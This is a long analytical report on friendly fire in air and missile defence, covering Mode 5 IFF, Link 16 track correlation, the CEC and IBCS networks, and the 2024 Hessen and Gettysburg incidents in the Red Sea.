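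Patriot's design also leaves crews more room to prevent mistakes than Ding allows. His doubts about what experienced operators could have done in 2003 fit the crew that shot down the Tornado better than the battery further south, which, according to Riggs's sources, had time to examine its data and held fire on the other F/A-18. Hawley's view is compatible with both design and training as explanations, since he too complains of an "irreversible waterfall" and wants developers to try out prototypes with skilled operators. The software determines which errors reach a crew and how much the crew can see of them, and training affects how the crew responds.

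### How much training and better displays can do

The usual reply to Hawley's pessimism is that people supervised Patriot badly because the Army prepared them badly, and that good training and displays would greatly improve supervision. The West Point results on training are encouraging, but the Army's experience in 2006 is a warning that courses achieve little if soldiers can finish them without acquiring the skill. Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down the wrong aircraft, call stringent training necessary but "not a panacea". They chose cases in which supervision had failed, so their study cannot show how often it succeeds. Their three conditions for real control are still a practical test. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise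 a recommendation before acting on it. Training can meet the first condition, but the second depends largely on data links and the air picture, and the third on having enough time.

Better displays could help crews scrutinize Patriot's output. A review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify an output themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A Patriot screen built on this principle would show which criteria a track had met. The crew tracking the Tornado could then have seen that the system had already counted the missing IFF reply in classifying the aircraft as a threat.

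Warnings alone are a weaker remedy. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts for drivers who relied too heavily on its steering software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that drivers could easily ignore the instructions, that the effect was unclear, and that the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

The evidence partly supports the reply. People catch more of a machine's mistakes when they are good at the task and can see evidence that the machine did not select. The studies do not show that training can keep someone alert through weeks of correct labels, or let them work out what is in the sky in ten seconds. An army that wants its supervisors to prevent fratricide therefore has to give them a second source of information and enough time to use it, and accept that it may be unable to provide either against a ballistic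 missile.

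## Mode 5 and Link 16, the systems allies use to identify themselves

In allied air operations, a crew that doubts its own display relies mostly on two systems for other evidence. Mode 5 lets a radar operator query an aircraft directly to check whether it is friendly. Link 16 is a radio network on which aircraft, ships and missile batteries share their positions and what they detect. In March 2003 the Tornado's transponder was probably not working and the Patriot battery had no data link, so the crew that fired had neither kind of evidence.

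### How Mode 5 works

Mode 5 replaces Mode 4, the encrypted IFF system that the Defense Science Board harshly criticized after the Iraq war. In both systems, an interrogator, usually mounted with a radar, sends an encrypted signal and checks the transponder's encrypted reply. The US National Security Agency certifies Mode 5's encryption, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, on work up to 2014.

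The code also depends on the time. Mode 5 changes it every few seconds, according to the defence magazine Armada International, so a recorded question soon becomes useless to an enemy. But both sets must agree on the time as well as the key, so a transponder with a wrong clock can fail to reply, just like one with the wrong key.

Mode 4 belonged to a system that had been in use for 40 years. FlightGlobal listed its weaknesses as limited range, replies that garbled one another, signals that faded after bouncing off the ground or other surfaces, and interference from civil air traffic control. Mode 5 uses a new signal to reduce these problems. Each transponder also waits a short, random time before it answers, so two aircraft flying close together are less likely to garble each other's replies. Such garbling was one possible explanation for the missing replies from the two Black Hawks in 1994.

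Another new feature is lethal interrogation, a final query that a shooter sends just before firing. A Mode 5 transponder replies to it even in standby, when it does not reply to ordinary queries. This protects pilots who have silenced their transponders to avoid giving away their position, but it would not help an aircraft whose transponder had lost power, as the Tornado's probably had.

Mode 5 Level 1 is the basic question and answer. Level 2 adds an encrypted report of the aircraft's identity and its position from satellite navigation. With Level 1 alone, an operator looking at several aircraft close together may not be able to tell which one replied. A position report is easier to match to one radar track if the aircraft's navigation is accurate and nobody is jamming the satellite signal.

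### Tests and deadlines

The US armed services developed their Mode 5 equipment separately. In an early report, DOT&E noted that certification of the cryptographic computers was late because of fears that an enemy could forge the basic reply. In 2006 it warned in *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* that the Pentagon had no coherent plan for buying or testing the system. It saw a significant risk that, with so many programmes and manufacturers, some sets would not work together and would fail to prevent fratricide. In 2009, DOT&E reported false targets, poor reliability and "track swapping", where two tracks exchange identities or histories. Swapping is especially dangerous in an identification system because a friend can lose its friendly label to an enemy flying nearby.

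The largest public test took place off the US East Coast in June 2013. Over two weeks, American and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned flights, controlled by Aegis warships, AWACS aircraft or ground stations. They used equipment from several US and European manufacturers. DOT&E found that Mode 5 sets on F-15 and F-16 fighters, E-2C radar planes, several helicopters and the Army's Sentinel radar worked together. This was good evidence against its 2006 warning, at least for the types that took part.

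Patriot and Aegis did less well. DOT&E saw deficiencies in how they interrogated aircraft and put the details in a classified assessment. It reported publicly that both needed to improve their use of lethal interrogation, the feature meant to catch a mistake just before launch. The Aegis ship could not join the exercise at the start because the Navy's published instructions for switching on its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. DOT&E wanted both systems to return for the next joint test, which it expected in fiscal year 2017 or 2018.

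US forces reached initial capability with Mode 5 in 2014 and planned full capability by fiscal year 2020. The National Security Agency, NATO and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff required aircraft in service to move from Mode 4 to Mode 5 by 30 June 2020, according to ExecutiveBiz, a US defence business site. NATO's AWACS fleet was due to have the new equipment by 2018, according to *Current and Future*, a page by NAPMA, the agency that manages the fleet's modernisation. Britain ordered an upgrade for all its military platforms, and Shephard's *New IFF upgrade offer widens* reported that the manufacturers, Leonardo and Hensoldt, were also offering it abroad.

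Some allies started late, including Bulgaria, which held the first meeting of its upgrade project in January 2020, five months before the deadline. The project covered 16 air defence radars, six ships, six helicopters and two transport aircraft, according to the NCI Agency's *Agency kicks off work on Bulgarian NATO Combat Identification System upgrades* (2020). The agency, which buys communications systems for NATO, wrote that Mode 5 would be used for all NATO operations "in time". The 2020 deadline is therefore poor evidence of how many allied aircraft can reply to a Mode 5 interrogation today.

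The number of aircraft equipped with Mode 5 can matter more than how reliably it works. If 80 of 100 friendly aircraft carry Mode 5 and 95 percent of their sets answer, 76 aircraft will reply and 24 will be silent. Improving the sets until 99 percent answer would still leave about 21 silent. Equipping the other 20 aircraft with sets that answer 95 percent of the time would leave only five.

### What a better transponder cannot do

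Stronger encryption makes a correct reply more trustworthy, but getting no reply is as ambiguous as before. The aircraft may be a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong cryptographic key, or a friend that has no transponder.

Mode 5 also cannot show that an aircraft is an enemy. The US armed services agreed in the early 1990s that no single measurement could do so and that they would need to combine many sources, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, another chapter of the 1993 congressional study. Perhaps the simplest method, apart from looking, is to listen for the aircraft's radio and radar. Each type of aircraft transmits on characteristic frequencies, and a radar's pulses have a characteristic shape and rhythm. An aircraft that transmits nothing gives no such evidence, although the study suggested that false radio messages might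 provoke an enemy into transmitting. According to DOT&E, combining Mode 5 with such methods to identify enemies and neutrals too was something for the future.

Partners who are not allowed to receive the cryptography are a harder problem, because more engineering will not solve it. The United States releases Mode 5's keys and equipment from government to government, and a country outside NATO may get them late or not at all. Since 2020, NATO has required stronger cryptography for taking part in its operations, so a partner without it has to stay out or rely on special arrangements. *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, from the think tank CSIS, treats both policy and technology as barriers to linking allied forces.

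The usual substitutes are unencrypted codes and agreed routes and times. An enemy can copy an unencrypted code, and a damaged aircraft may be unable to keep to its route or schedule. These arrangements can work well when a few partner aircraft fly predictable missions. They are much less reliable when many aircraft take off at short notice, which is also when an air defence crew has the least time to check a schedule.

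### What Link 16 passes on

A crew can still recognise a silent friend if another unit has identified it. Units share such identifications over Link 16, each transmitting in its own assigned time slots. Some messages give the sender's own position and identity, while others describe an aircraft that the sender is tracking. According to Knogin, a company that sells software for reading Link 16 data, these track messages include a track number, position, speed, heading and an identity such as "friend" or "unknown". To save radio capacity, normally only the unit with the best data on an object reports it.

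Link 16 messages that report the sender's own position are a useful check on IFF. An aircraft whose transponder has failed can still appear as a friend if its Link 16 terminal works and the air defense battery is on the network. However, both systems can fail together, for instance if the aircraft loses all electrical power.

US planners call the goal a single integrated air picture, which Stevens, in *Single Integrated Air Picture*, defines as one that shows and tracks every object in the air and distinguishes friend from foe. In the 2013 test, however, some command systems that had received a Mode 5 identification could not pass it directly over Link 16, because the services had not all installed the same version of the message standard. Analysts had to reconstruct the missing data afterwards, a slow and complicated process. In combat, one unit could have known that an aircraft was friendly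 while another on the same network did not. DOT&E reported that the services were writing new software to fix the problem.

### How one aircraft becomes two

Before software can combine reports from several units, it has to decide which tracks describe the same object, a step engineers call correlation. *Considerations for multiple hypothesis correlation on tactical platforms* (Thomas and Turpen, 2013) explains that correlation is harder between units than within one radar because the receiving unit gets the other unit's processed track and not the measurements behind it. During the Vietnam War, data links helped US warships warn and guide pilots over North Vietnam, but the same aircraft often appeared as several contacts. *From NTDS to JADC2* (2026), a blog essay on the history of these networks, attributes this to differences in the ships' radar errors, navigation errors and scanning rates.

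A simple case shows how such an error can endanger a friend. Two allies are tracking the same friendly transport plane. One ally's warship is 200 km from the plane, and its radar is misaligned by one degree. At that distance, the misalignment shifts the plane sideways by about 3.5 km:

200 km × sin 1° ≈ 3.5 km

The other ally has a missile battery much closer to the plane, and its radar locates the plane correctly. The two tracks are at least 3 km apart, too far for the software to merge them, so everyone's screen shows two aircraft flying side by side. The warship has received a Mode 5 reply and labels its track "friend". The battery has no Mode 5 interrogator, so it labels its track "unknown".

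When a friendly transport appears on a battery's screen as two tracks, one correctly labelled and one unknown, the correct label puts the plane in more danger. The crew were expecting one transport and can already see it, so the unknown track looks like a different aircraft, perhaps an enemy using the transport as cover. If they mark it as hostile, Link 16 sends that label to every unit on the network. A fighter pilot sees the hostile symbol but can't see that it was a guess. Anyone who checks with radar will find a real aircraft at that position, which seems to confirm the report.

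The two tracks may also merge later. When the plane is 150 km from the warship, the error has shrunk to 2.6 km and the software treats the two tracks as one aircraft. That aircraft now has two identities, and a rule or an operator must determine which one to keep. If the result is "hostile", every screen shows the plane as an enemy even though it answered IFF correctly.

Relaxing the merging rule to 5 km would have prevented all this, but the warship might then merge the transport's track with that of an enemy flying 4 km away and label the enemy friendly. A better remedy is to correct the misalignment. If a friendly aircraft reports its exact position through Link 16 or Mode 5 Level 2, the warship can compare the report with its own radar, find the one-degree error and adjust every track. This works if the error is steady and at least one aircraft in view is reporting accurately.

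Software can cause the same confusion even when the radars are perfectly aligned. Every combat system is supposed to follow the message standard, but each processes the messages in its own way, and some misread them or fail to receive them. CNA's *Navy Interoperability* describes a hypothetical case, which it says is very common, in which a destroyer, an AWACS and a fighter disagree about a jet's position, course or identity without any of their crews knowing it. Hidden disagreements are the most dangerous because a crew that knew about one could ask the others by voice radio.

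### CNA's warning about autonomous systems

CNA has studied these errors since 1984, when its analysts found that Aegis was excellent at tracking aircraft but much less effective at sharing its tracks. During exercises, CNA places observers beside the crews and records what every screen shows. It then compares the recordings with the aircraft's satellite navigation data and searches the stored messages for the cause of any difference. Some problems had fixes within months.

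Work in the 1990s helped produce a new correlation method that almost all US and allied weapon systems now use. About ten years later, more errors appeared as forces connected several data links and programmers interpreted the new standard in different ways. The Navy then revised its rules for sharing and processing tracks. Given this history, a single upgrade is unlikely to end the problem, because each new connection creates more ways for two systems' data to conflict.

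In 2017 CNA concluded that the US military had "significant and persistent interoperability challenges" that made its forces less effective and increased the risk of fratricide and civilian casualties. It added that the problem could be even greater for autonomous systems. The past difficulties are well documented, and the forecast about autonomous systems is reasonable because a crew that sees two symbols where it expected one can ask or wait. An autonomous weapon will treat the second symbol as a second aircraft unless its designers foresaw the error.

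CNA's *Insights for the Third Offset*, a summary of the 2017 study, recommends robust IFF measures in autonomous weapons, live events to test whether systems work together, and monitoring for misidentifications. It also recommends that the Pentagon look for points of friction within coalitions. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that even if autonomous systems share their target classifications, they could still fail to agree on what to do.

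### Sharing measurements instead of finished tracks

Newer command systems are designed to avoid the correlation problem by sharing data at an earlier stage. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) sends radar and IFF measurements between ships and aircraft, and a processor on each one combines them into a single track. In the example above, the processor would have the warship's radar measurements rather than only a misplaced track, but it would still have to correct the misalignment.

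CEC reached full operational capability in 2005, but its effectiveness is still hard to judge from public evidence. In March 2025 the Navy tested it on the cruiser *Chosin*, which tracked targets together with the destroyer *Mustin*. The exercises revealed performance problems in both CEC and Aegis, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and mechanical and electrical trouble on the cruiser cut the test short. DOT&E does not yet have enough data to say whether CEC is effective in the versions used on current Aegis ships, the *Zumwalt* destroyers and the newest carriers. The Navy expects to finish testing these versions in fiscal year 2028.

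The US Army's equivalent is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). *IBCS at the Crossroads* (Laird, 2026) describes how older Patriot, THAAD and short-range air defence units each had their own radar picture, firing logic and command post. IBCS connects radars, launchers and command posts through a common network, so soldiers can use one unit's radar to direct another's missile. The Army calls this "any-sensor, best-weapon".

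A shared picture helps prevent fratricide mainly because a crew no longer depends on one radar. If interference between Patriot radars did create the false missile near Karbala in 2003, a Sentinel radar, a different type, might have shown nothing there. A crew without a data link, like the one that shot at the Tornado, would gain nothing until its equipment arrived. A shared picture can also make an error worse, because it sends a wrong identity to every connected launcher at once.

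Northrop Grumman, which makes IBCS, says the system has succeeded in all 32 of its flight tests since 2015 (*Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test*, ASDNews, 2025). On 2 October 2025, soldiers used it to destroy two manoeuvring cruise missiles with the first interceptor fired at each (Pierce, *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, 2025).

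These tests are good evidence that IBCS can hit an enemy missile. They are weak evidence about friendly fire, which depends on how it treats thousands of friendly flights. A common statistical rule says that if *n* trials produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. With friendly aircraft as numerous as in Iraq in 2003, an error on one flight in about 4,600 would be enough to make half of all missile alarms false. To show that IBCS does better than that, the Army would need about 13,800 friendly flights without an error:

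3 × 4,600 = 13,800

No army can stage that many flights for a test, so it must rely largely on simulation, which has been the weak part of the IBCS programme. After the first full operational test, DOT&E recommended corrections in a classified report of March 2023. In *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, DOT&E was still asking the Army to complete and demonstrate those corrections. The follow-on test began late, in June 2025, because of problems with the simulated threats. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that the Army had not fully resolved these problems and had to repeat part of the test. This delayed the verdict on whether the system is effective, which will also be classified. The test plan includes sustained operations with live aircraft, which could reveal identification errors that a missile shot would not.

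Armies are already adopting IBCS. Poland held its first live-fire exercise with the system at Ustka on the Baltic coast, and a US officer quoted in Defense Daily's *Poland Conducts Successful IBCS Operational Demo As It Nears FOC Milestone* said the country would have a Patriot force using it by the end of 2025. Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* reports that by September 2026 IBCS was in service with Polish forces and entering service with American ones. The US Army plans to use the results of its follow-on test in deciding whether to field the system in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. NATO (2026) announced that its members had moved a project for the alliance's future surveillance capabilities to the next stage in February 2026.

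None of these projects gives a whole coalition a single air picture. Behrens, a US Army colonel, had commanded a Patriot battery in Iraq in 2003 and later a battalion that tested IBCS. In *Joint Air and Missile Defense Mission Command* (2018), he complained that the United States had no single command system for air and missile defence even within its own forces, since the Army was building IBCS while the Navy had CEC. He added that the United States shared only limited information with partners, including many that had bought its missiles and radars. The commentary site Defense Opinion blames unconnected coalition air pictures for a friendly-fire incident in the 2026 campaign against Iran. An ally that has Patriot but not IBCS still has to exchange finished tracks over Link 16, and a partner with neither Link 16 nor Mode 5 depends on others to add its aircraft to the air picture.

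## Two mistaken engagements by warships in the Red Sea in 2024

In 2024, two warships in the Red Sea fired at friendly aircraft. The German frigate *Hessen* shot at an American drone in February and missed. In December the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F fighter and nearly hit another. Both ships were defending against the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking merchant ships and their escorts with drones and missiles. Comparing the two cases gives some idea of how much of the risk comes from working with allies, because the *Hessen* and the drone belonged to different countries and missions, while the *Gettysburg* and the fighters belonged to the same navy and carrier group and all carried the Mode 5 identification system and the Link 16 data link.

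### A drone that nobody claimed

The *Hessen* had just arrived for Aspides, an EU mission to protect shipping. Seventeen EU countries and Norway took part, and five countries sent ships, according to the German defence ministry's announcement *Bundestag beschließt Mandat für EUNAVFOR Aspides*.

Accounts date the engagement from 24 to 27 February but agree on most of what happened. The frigate's long-range radar picked up an unknown drone. It was moving fast with its IFF transponder off, and 15 merchant ships were in the area, according to a German official quoted by Bruxelles2 (2024). The crew tried to identify the drone by calling it but got no result. They also told nearby allied ships and aircraft about it, according to a government briefing to the German parliament reprinted in marineforum's *"Hesse" on fire*. Nobody identified the drone as theirs, and the frigate's commander ordered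 the crew to fire. They launched two SM-2 long-range missiles.

It is less clear what the Americans answered. TWZ's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* reports only that efforts to clarify the matter with US forces failed. The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* quotes a ministry spokesman, Michael Stempfle, as saying that communications with allies "didn't work", but in TWZ's article he says this about the missiles. The German broadcaster DW describes the allies' response as either missing or negative. Silence could mean that the question never reached anyone who knew. A firm denial would be much stronger evidence that the drone was not American, provided that the person answering could see every American flight.

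The drone was an MQ-9 Reaper on a separate counter-terrorism mission, according to DefenseMirror's *Guided Missiles Fired from German Frigate Miss U.S. MQ-9 Reaper Drone*. Secrecy could therefore explain both why its transponder was silent and why no ally claimed it. Suppose a frigate meets ten hostile drones and ten allied ones, and two of the allied drones are on secret missions, with their transponders off and no entry in the shared air picture. An IFF query identifies eight drones as friendly and leaves 12 unknown. Asking the allies about those 12 identifies no more, although two are friendly. As with the Tornado in 2003, the lack of a response to the second check is no further evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

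The drone's behaviour also did not show whether it was hostile. marineforum reports that it was flying past the frigate, not towards it, at less than 500 km/h, but it could still have been heading for a merchant ship.

The head of the German navy, Vice Admiral Jan Christian Kaack, called the engagement "textbook". According to DW, the rules were to detect the object, ask allies whether it was theirs, and treat it as hostile if they did not claim it. The EU's diplomatic service described the mission more restrictively in *German ship FGS Hessen destroys Unmanned Sea Vehicle* (EEAS, 2024), a statement about a later engagement, which said that any response would always follow an attack. No account reports that the Reaper attacked anything. If Kaack is right that the crew did everything correctly, the weakness was in the procedure, and another crew following it would also have fired.

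The missiles missed because of a fault in one of the frigate's radar systems, which the crew quickly found and fixed, according to the parliamentary briefing. marineforum adds that the SM-2 was originally meant for fast bombers and missiles coming straight at the ship, and that a target crossing at a distance is harder to hit. The only repair the briefing mentions made the frigate more likely to hit whatever it fired at next, whether friend or enemy. The *Hessen* escorted 27 merchant ships and repelled four Houthi attacks before returning home, according to Hansa's *"Hessen" back*. This record is good evidence that its weapons worked, but little evidence of how well it could recognise a friend.

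### Who commanded what

Several commands operated in the same waters. The United States ran Operation Prosperity Guardian, which also protected shipping, through a task force in Bahrain. Aspides had its headquarters in Larissa, Greece, but the Italian admiral who was to lead it at sea had not yet taken charge, because Italy's parliament was not due to consider the mandate until 5 March. France, Spain and Italy directed their own ships from their capitals. The *Hessen* was outside the American command and communications structure, so its question had to pass between organisations. No commander in the area had authority over both the frigate and the drone.

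According to marineforum, US Central Command controlled the drone from Bahrain. If so, the people who could have answered the *Hessen*'s query may have been close to those who received it. The magazine suggests that the Americans either lacked a clear picture themselves or were not supposed to have one, because the drone was flying for another agency. It also says that in some operations US ships do not share their Link 16 picture with allies outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but it gives no evidence that this happened in the *Hessen*'s case.

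Incompatible equipment probably doesn't explain the mistake, because the US Navy had earlier included frigates of the *Hessen*'s class in the air defences of its own carrier group and certified them for the job. Giving an American officer access to information on every US flight, including secret ones, might have been enough to prevent the shot. The officer could have told the frigate to hold fire without saying what the drone was doing or whose it was.

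### A fighter mistaken for a missile

The *Gettysburg* was guarding the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. On 4 December 2025 the US Navy released a redacted report of the investigation into the shootdown. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote it at length. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), by Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs the evening from the same report. The times below are in GMT, three hours behind Yemen.

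On 21 December the carrier launched its first strike on the Houthis. At 18:15, just before the strike aircraft took off, the *Gettysburg* lost its Link 16 connection, which stayed down until after 21:00. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected. By about 20:00 an E-2D radar plane had reported 11 incoming threats, and commanders were reassigning returning strike jets to hunt drones and missiles. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to raise concerns. At 21:09 two ships each fired at an incoming missile. By 21:51 the remaining strike aircraft had landed, and people on the *Gettysburg* believed every friendly aircraft was back.

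In fact, several aircraft were still flying. At 23:23 the cruiser detected two incoming tracks, an F/A-18F configured as a tanker and another that had recently taken fuel from it. The first was flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The cruiser's crew identified both as Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Within about two minutes they had announced the engagement by radio and launched an SM-2 at the first jet. They launched another at the second about 40 seconds later.

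The first crew thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered them both. The second crew switched on their afterburners and considered ejecting. They stayed in the jet because they saw the missile's motor burn out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

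### What Aegis did and what people decided

The *Gettysburg*'s Aegis combat system can fire automatically, but on this night the captain decided to shoot. The table draws partly on Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay by Kevin Eyer, who commanded three Aegis cruisers before he retired.

| Function | What Aegis does automatically | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Forms tracks from radar returns | Reduced radar coverage so that a helicopter could land |
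| Gather evidence of identity | Queries IFF and exchanges Link 16 reports | Judged the evidence from several consoles and took the jets for missiles |
| Last check before firing | Sends a Mode 5 query and blocks the shot if the reply is positive | Relied on the check without knowing that IFF was faulty |
| Decide to fire | Nothing in this engagement | The captain decided, with two officers who ran the air defence |
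| Launch and guide | Carries out the launch and guides the missile | Gave and passed on the order |
| Stop | Nothing, unless new data or an order arrives | Had the authority to stop, but nobody gave an order for almost five minutes |

In *"Status of the Force" speech as delivered*, McLane describes what the crew of another Aegis ship, the destroyer *The Sullivans*, did during an engagement two days later. One officer saw a ballistic missile launch and another called the captain, who took 30 seconds to arrive. Meanwhile, the team checked its systems and its authority to fire, and the order came only after those checks. People can stop such a sequence at several points, but on the *Gettysburg* they were all working from the same wrong identification.

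The automatic check before firing stops a shot only if the ship receives a positive IFF reply, so it cannot protect a friendly jet if the ship's own IFF is not working. Designers could make Aegis block every shot while its IFF is faulty, but a ship whose IFF often failed would then often be defenceless. A prominent warning would be safer, since the captain could still fire but would know that the lack of a reply was not evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

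A label that a person enters can also trigger an automatic action. In a 2017 test of a different Aegis interceptor, a sailor mistakenly marked the target missile as friendly, which made the interceptor destroy itself, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*. On the *Gettysburg*, a "friendly" label would have been correct, but nobody with the right information entered it in time.

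### Eleven failures a day

In the week before the shootdown, the *Gettysburg*'s log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day. Five more occurred in the last five hours. According to TWZ, the display showed old replies, left out Mode 5 replies, or failed to match them with tracks from CEC, the group's radar-sharing network. The crew did not report the five failures to the carrier group, whose standing orders required working IFF on every US ship. The people on watch when the ship fired did not know that the system was faulty.

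A fault in the ship's equipment is more dangerous than a fault in one aircraft because it makes every friendly aircraft appear silent at once. If one friendly transponder in 20 fails to answer, two friendly jets would both fail by chance only once in 400 cases, and three only once in 8,000. A crew that trusts its own equipment will therefore become more convinced with each silent track that the aircraft are hostile. But if the fault is in the ship, the second and third silences are no further evidence of that.

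According to Eyer, the faults were partly in software that the Navy had rushed to the ship without telling the crew about its known defects. Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports of an aircraft's radar emissions tended to get stuck in it. One operator recognised the jet from its emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck. Another had received a positive Mode 5 reply. Then the helicopter landing blanked out a large part of the radar's coverage, and when the jet reappeared, somebody identified it as a missile. The AWACS crew in 1994 had lost track of the Black Hawks in a similar way when the helicopters flew behind mountains.

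Eyer wrote in February 2025, before the investigation came out, and relied on unnamed sources. The investigation supports his account of the IFF trouble and the reduced radar coverage. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships throughout the fleet. Eyer had heard that the jet was not transmitting its position over Link 16, but the investigation lists a problem with Link 16 position reports among the *Gettysburg*'s own deficiencies. The investigation's finding is more reliable, and it means that the jet may well have been identifying itself correctly through both IFF and Link 16. The E-2D overhead, which could have helped, also had radar trouble.

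### Five minutes without an order

People outside the cruiser could see the mistake. A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols where the *Gettysburg* had reported a missile. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Eyer says a woman on the air defence circuit identified the jet as friendly but was not persistent or forceful enough. The investigation found that the group's battle watch captain, who could have halted the engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

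An order in the first half minute could have prevented the second launch. After that, an order could at most have protected the third jet or perhaps diverted a missile already in the air. The group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. A superior therefore had only seconds between the cruiser's announcement and its launch to notice the error, be sure of it and get through on a busy circuit. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that commanders should have tightened control once they knew of faults in IFF and data links. But the group's staff did not know about the IFF faults, so commanders could have responded to them only if they had been reported promptly.

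Responsibility for the air battle was also divided. An officer on the *Truman* controlled the fighters, while the *Gettysburg* controlled missile defence. Members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the cruiser's air defence team attending the strike rehearsal. The cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides, which did not show where the defending fighters would be or when to hand targets over to them. The planners of the Tornado's return route and the Patriot positions had made much the same mistake in 2003.

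### How the Navy divided the blame

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the group, the group did not work well as a team, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup". Forceful backup means speaking up, and continuing to do so, when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The cruiser had operated with the group for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A staff officer complained that their joint exercise had lasted two days, with no time to try again when something went wrong.

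The investigators still held the captain responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they found his decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. They also found that he had little awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shots. These findings are hard to turn into a judgment of the captain alone, because he was responsible for a crew that failed to report the IFF faults but never received some of the information that would have saved the jet. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and proficiency.

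Air Force Times reported that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. Eyer stresses that the Navy did not remove him "for cause", which he takes as a sign that responsibility extended well beyond the ship. He also says the *Gettysburg* had performed badly in training before deployment, and that the Navy certified it anyway because there were too few cruisers. The Navy blacked out the names of those responsible and any punishments.

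### How much of this was due to the coalition

Much of what went wrong on the *Gettysburg* could happen between any two units. The crew trusted an IFF system that was not working, expected more missiles, and had trained too little with the people around them. Sharing a navy, equipment and a commander did not prevent these failures, so giving allies the same equipment will not prevent them either. Friendly fire within one force has also continued. An American pilot had to eject from an F-16 on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026).

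The coalition affected who could correct the error. In December the people who knew that the jets were friendly were on the same radio circuits as the cruiser, and their admiral could have ordered it to stop. In February the American headquarters could at most have asked the *Hessen* to hold fire, and it may not have been allowed to say why. Secrecy between allies was a much bigger obstacle for the frigate than any fault in its IFF. A lack of training is probably also harder to fix in a coalition. If seven days together out of 45 was too few for ships of one navy, ships from separate missions that first meet in a war zone are worse off.

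Two incidents are too few to show what share of friendly fire is due to coalitions. The worse outcome here occurred within a single navy, but that was partly luck, because the *Hessen* would probably have destroyed the uncrewed Reaper if the German ship's radar had worked properly.

### Repairs since 2024

After the shootdown, the *Truman* group flew much less for a time and tightened its missile defence procedures. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including the IFF problem, and begun 15 training initiatives, officials told TWZ. McLane says Navy specialists study missile shots and pass the lessons directly to the fleet. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs the Navy's combat system programmes, told Military Embedded Systems that the 2026 operations against Iran had shortened the time between spotting a problem and correcting it on a deployed ship.

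These measure effort and speed, not whether crews now misidentify friendly forces less often. In March 2026 DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reported continuing concerns about the stability of the software and the reliability of the hardware in the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar, the type the *Gettysburg* carries. It judged one recent version of Aegis "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and poor availability. That judgment dates from March 2025, three months after the shootdown, so it cannot show whether later repairs worked. The Navy expects to finish testing this series of Aegis versions in fiscal year 2027, and DOT&E's report on the results will be classified.

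## The 2026 losses over Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait and an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and US Central Command attributed all four losses to friendly fire. Both incidents happened during the war with Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February. Much less is known about them than about the *Gettysburg* case, because no full investigation of either is public.

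### Three accounts of the Kuwait shootdown

The F-15Es went down at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, when it was still 1 March in Washington. The main official account is a short press release from US Central Command, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

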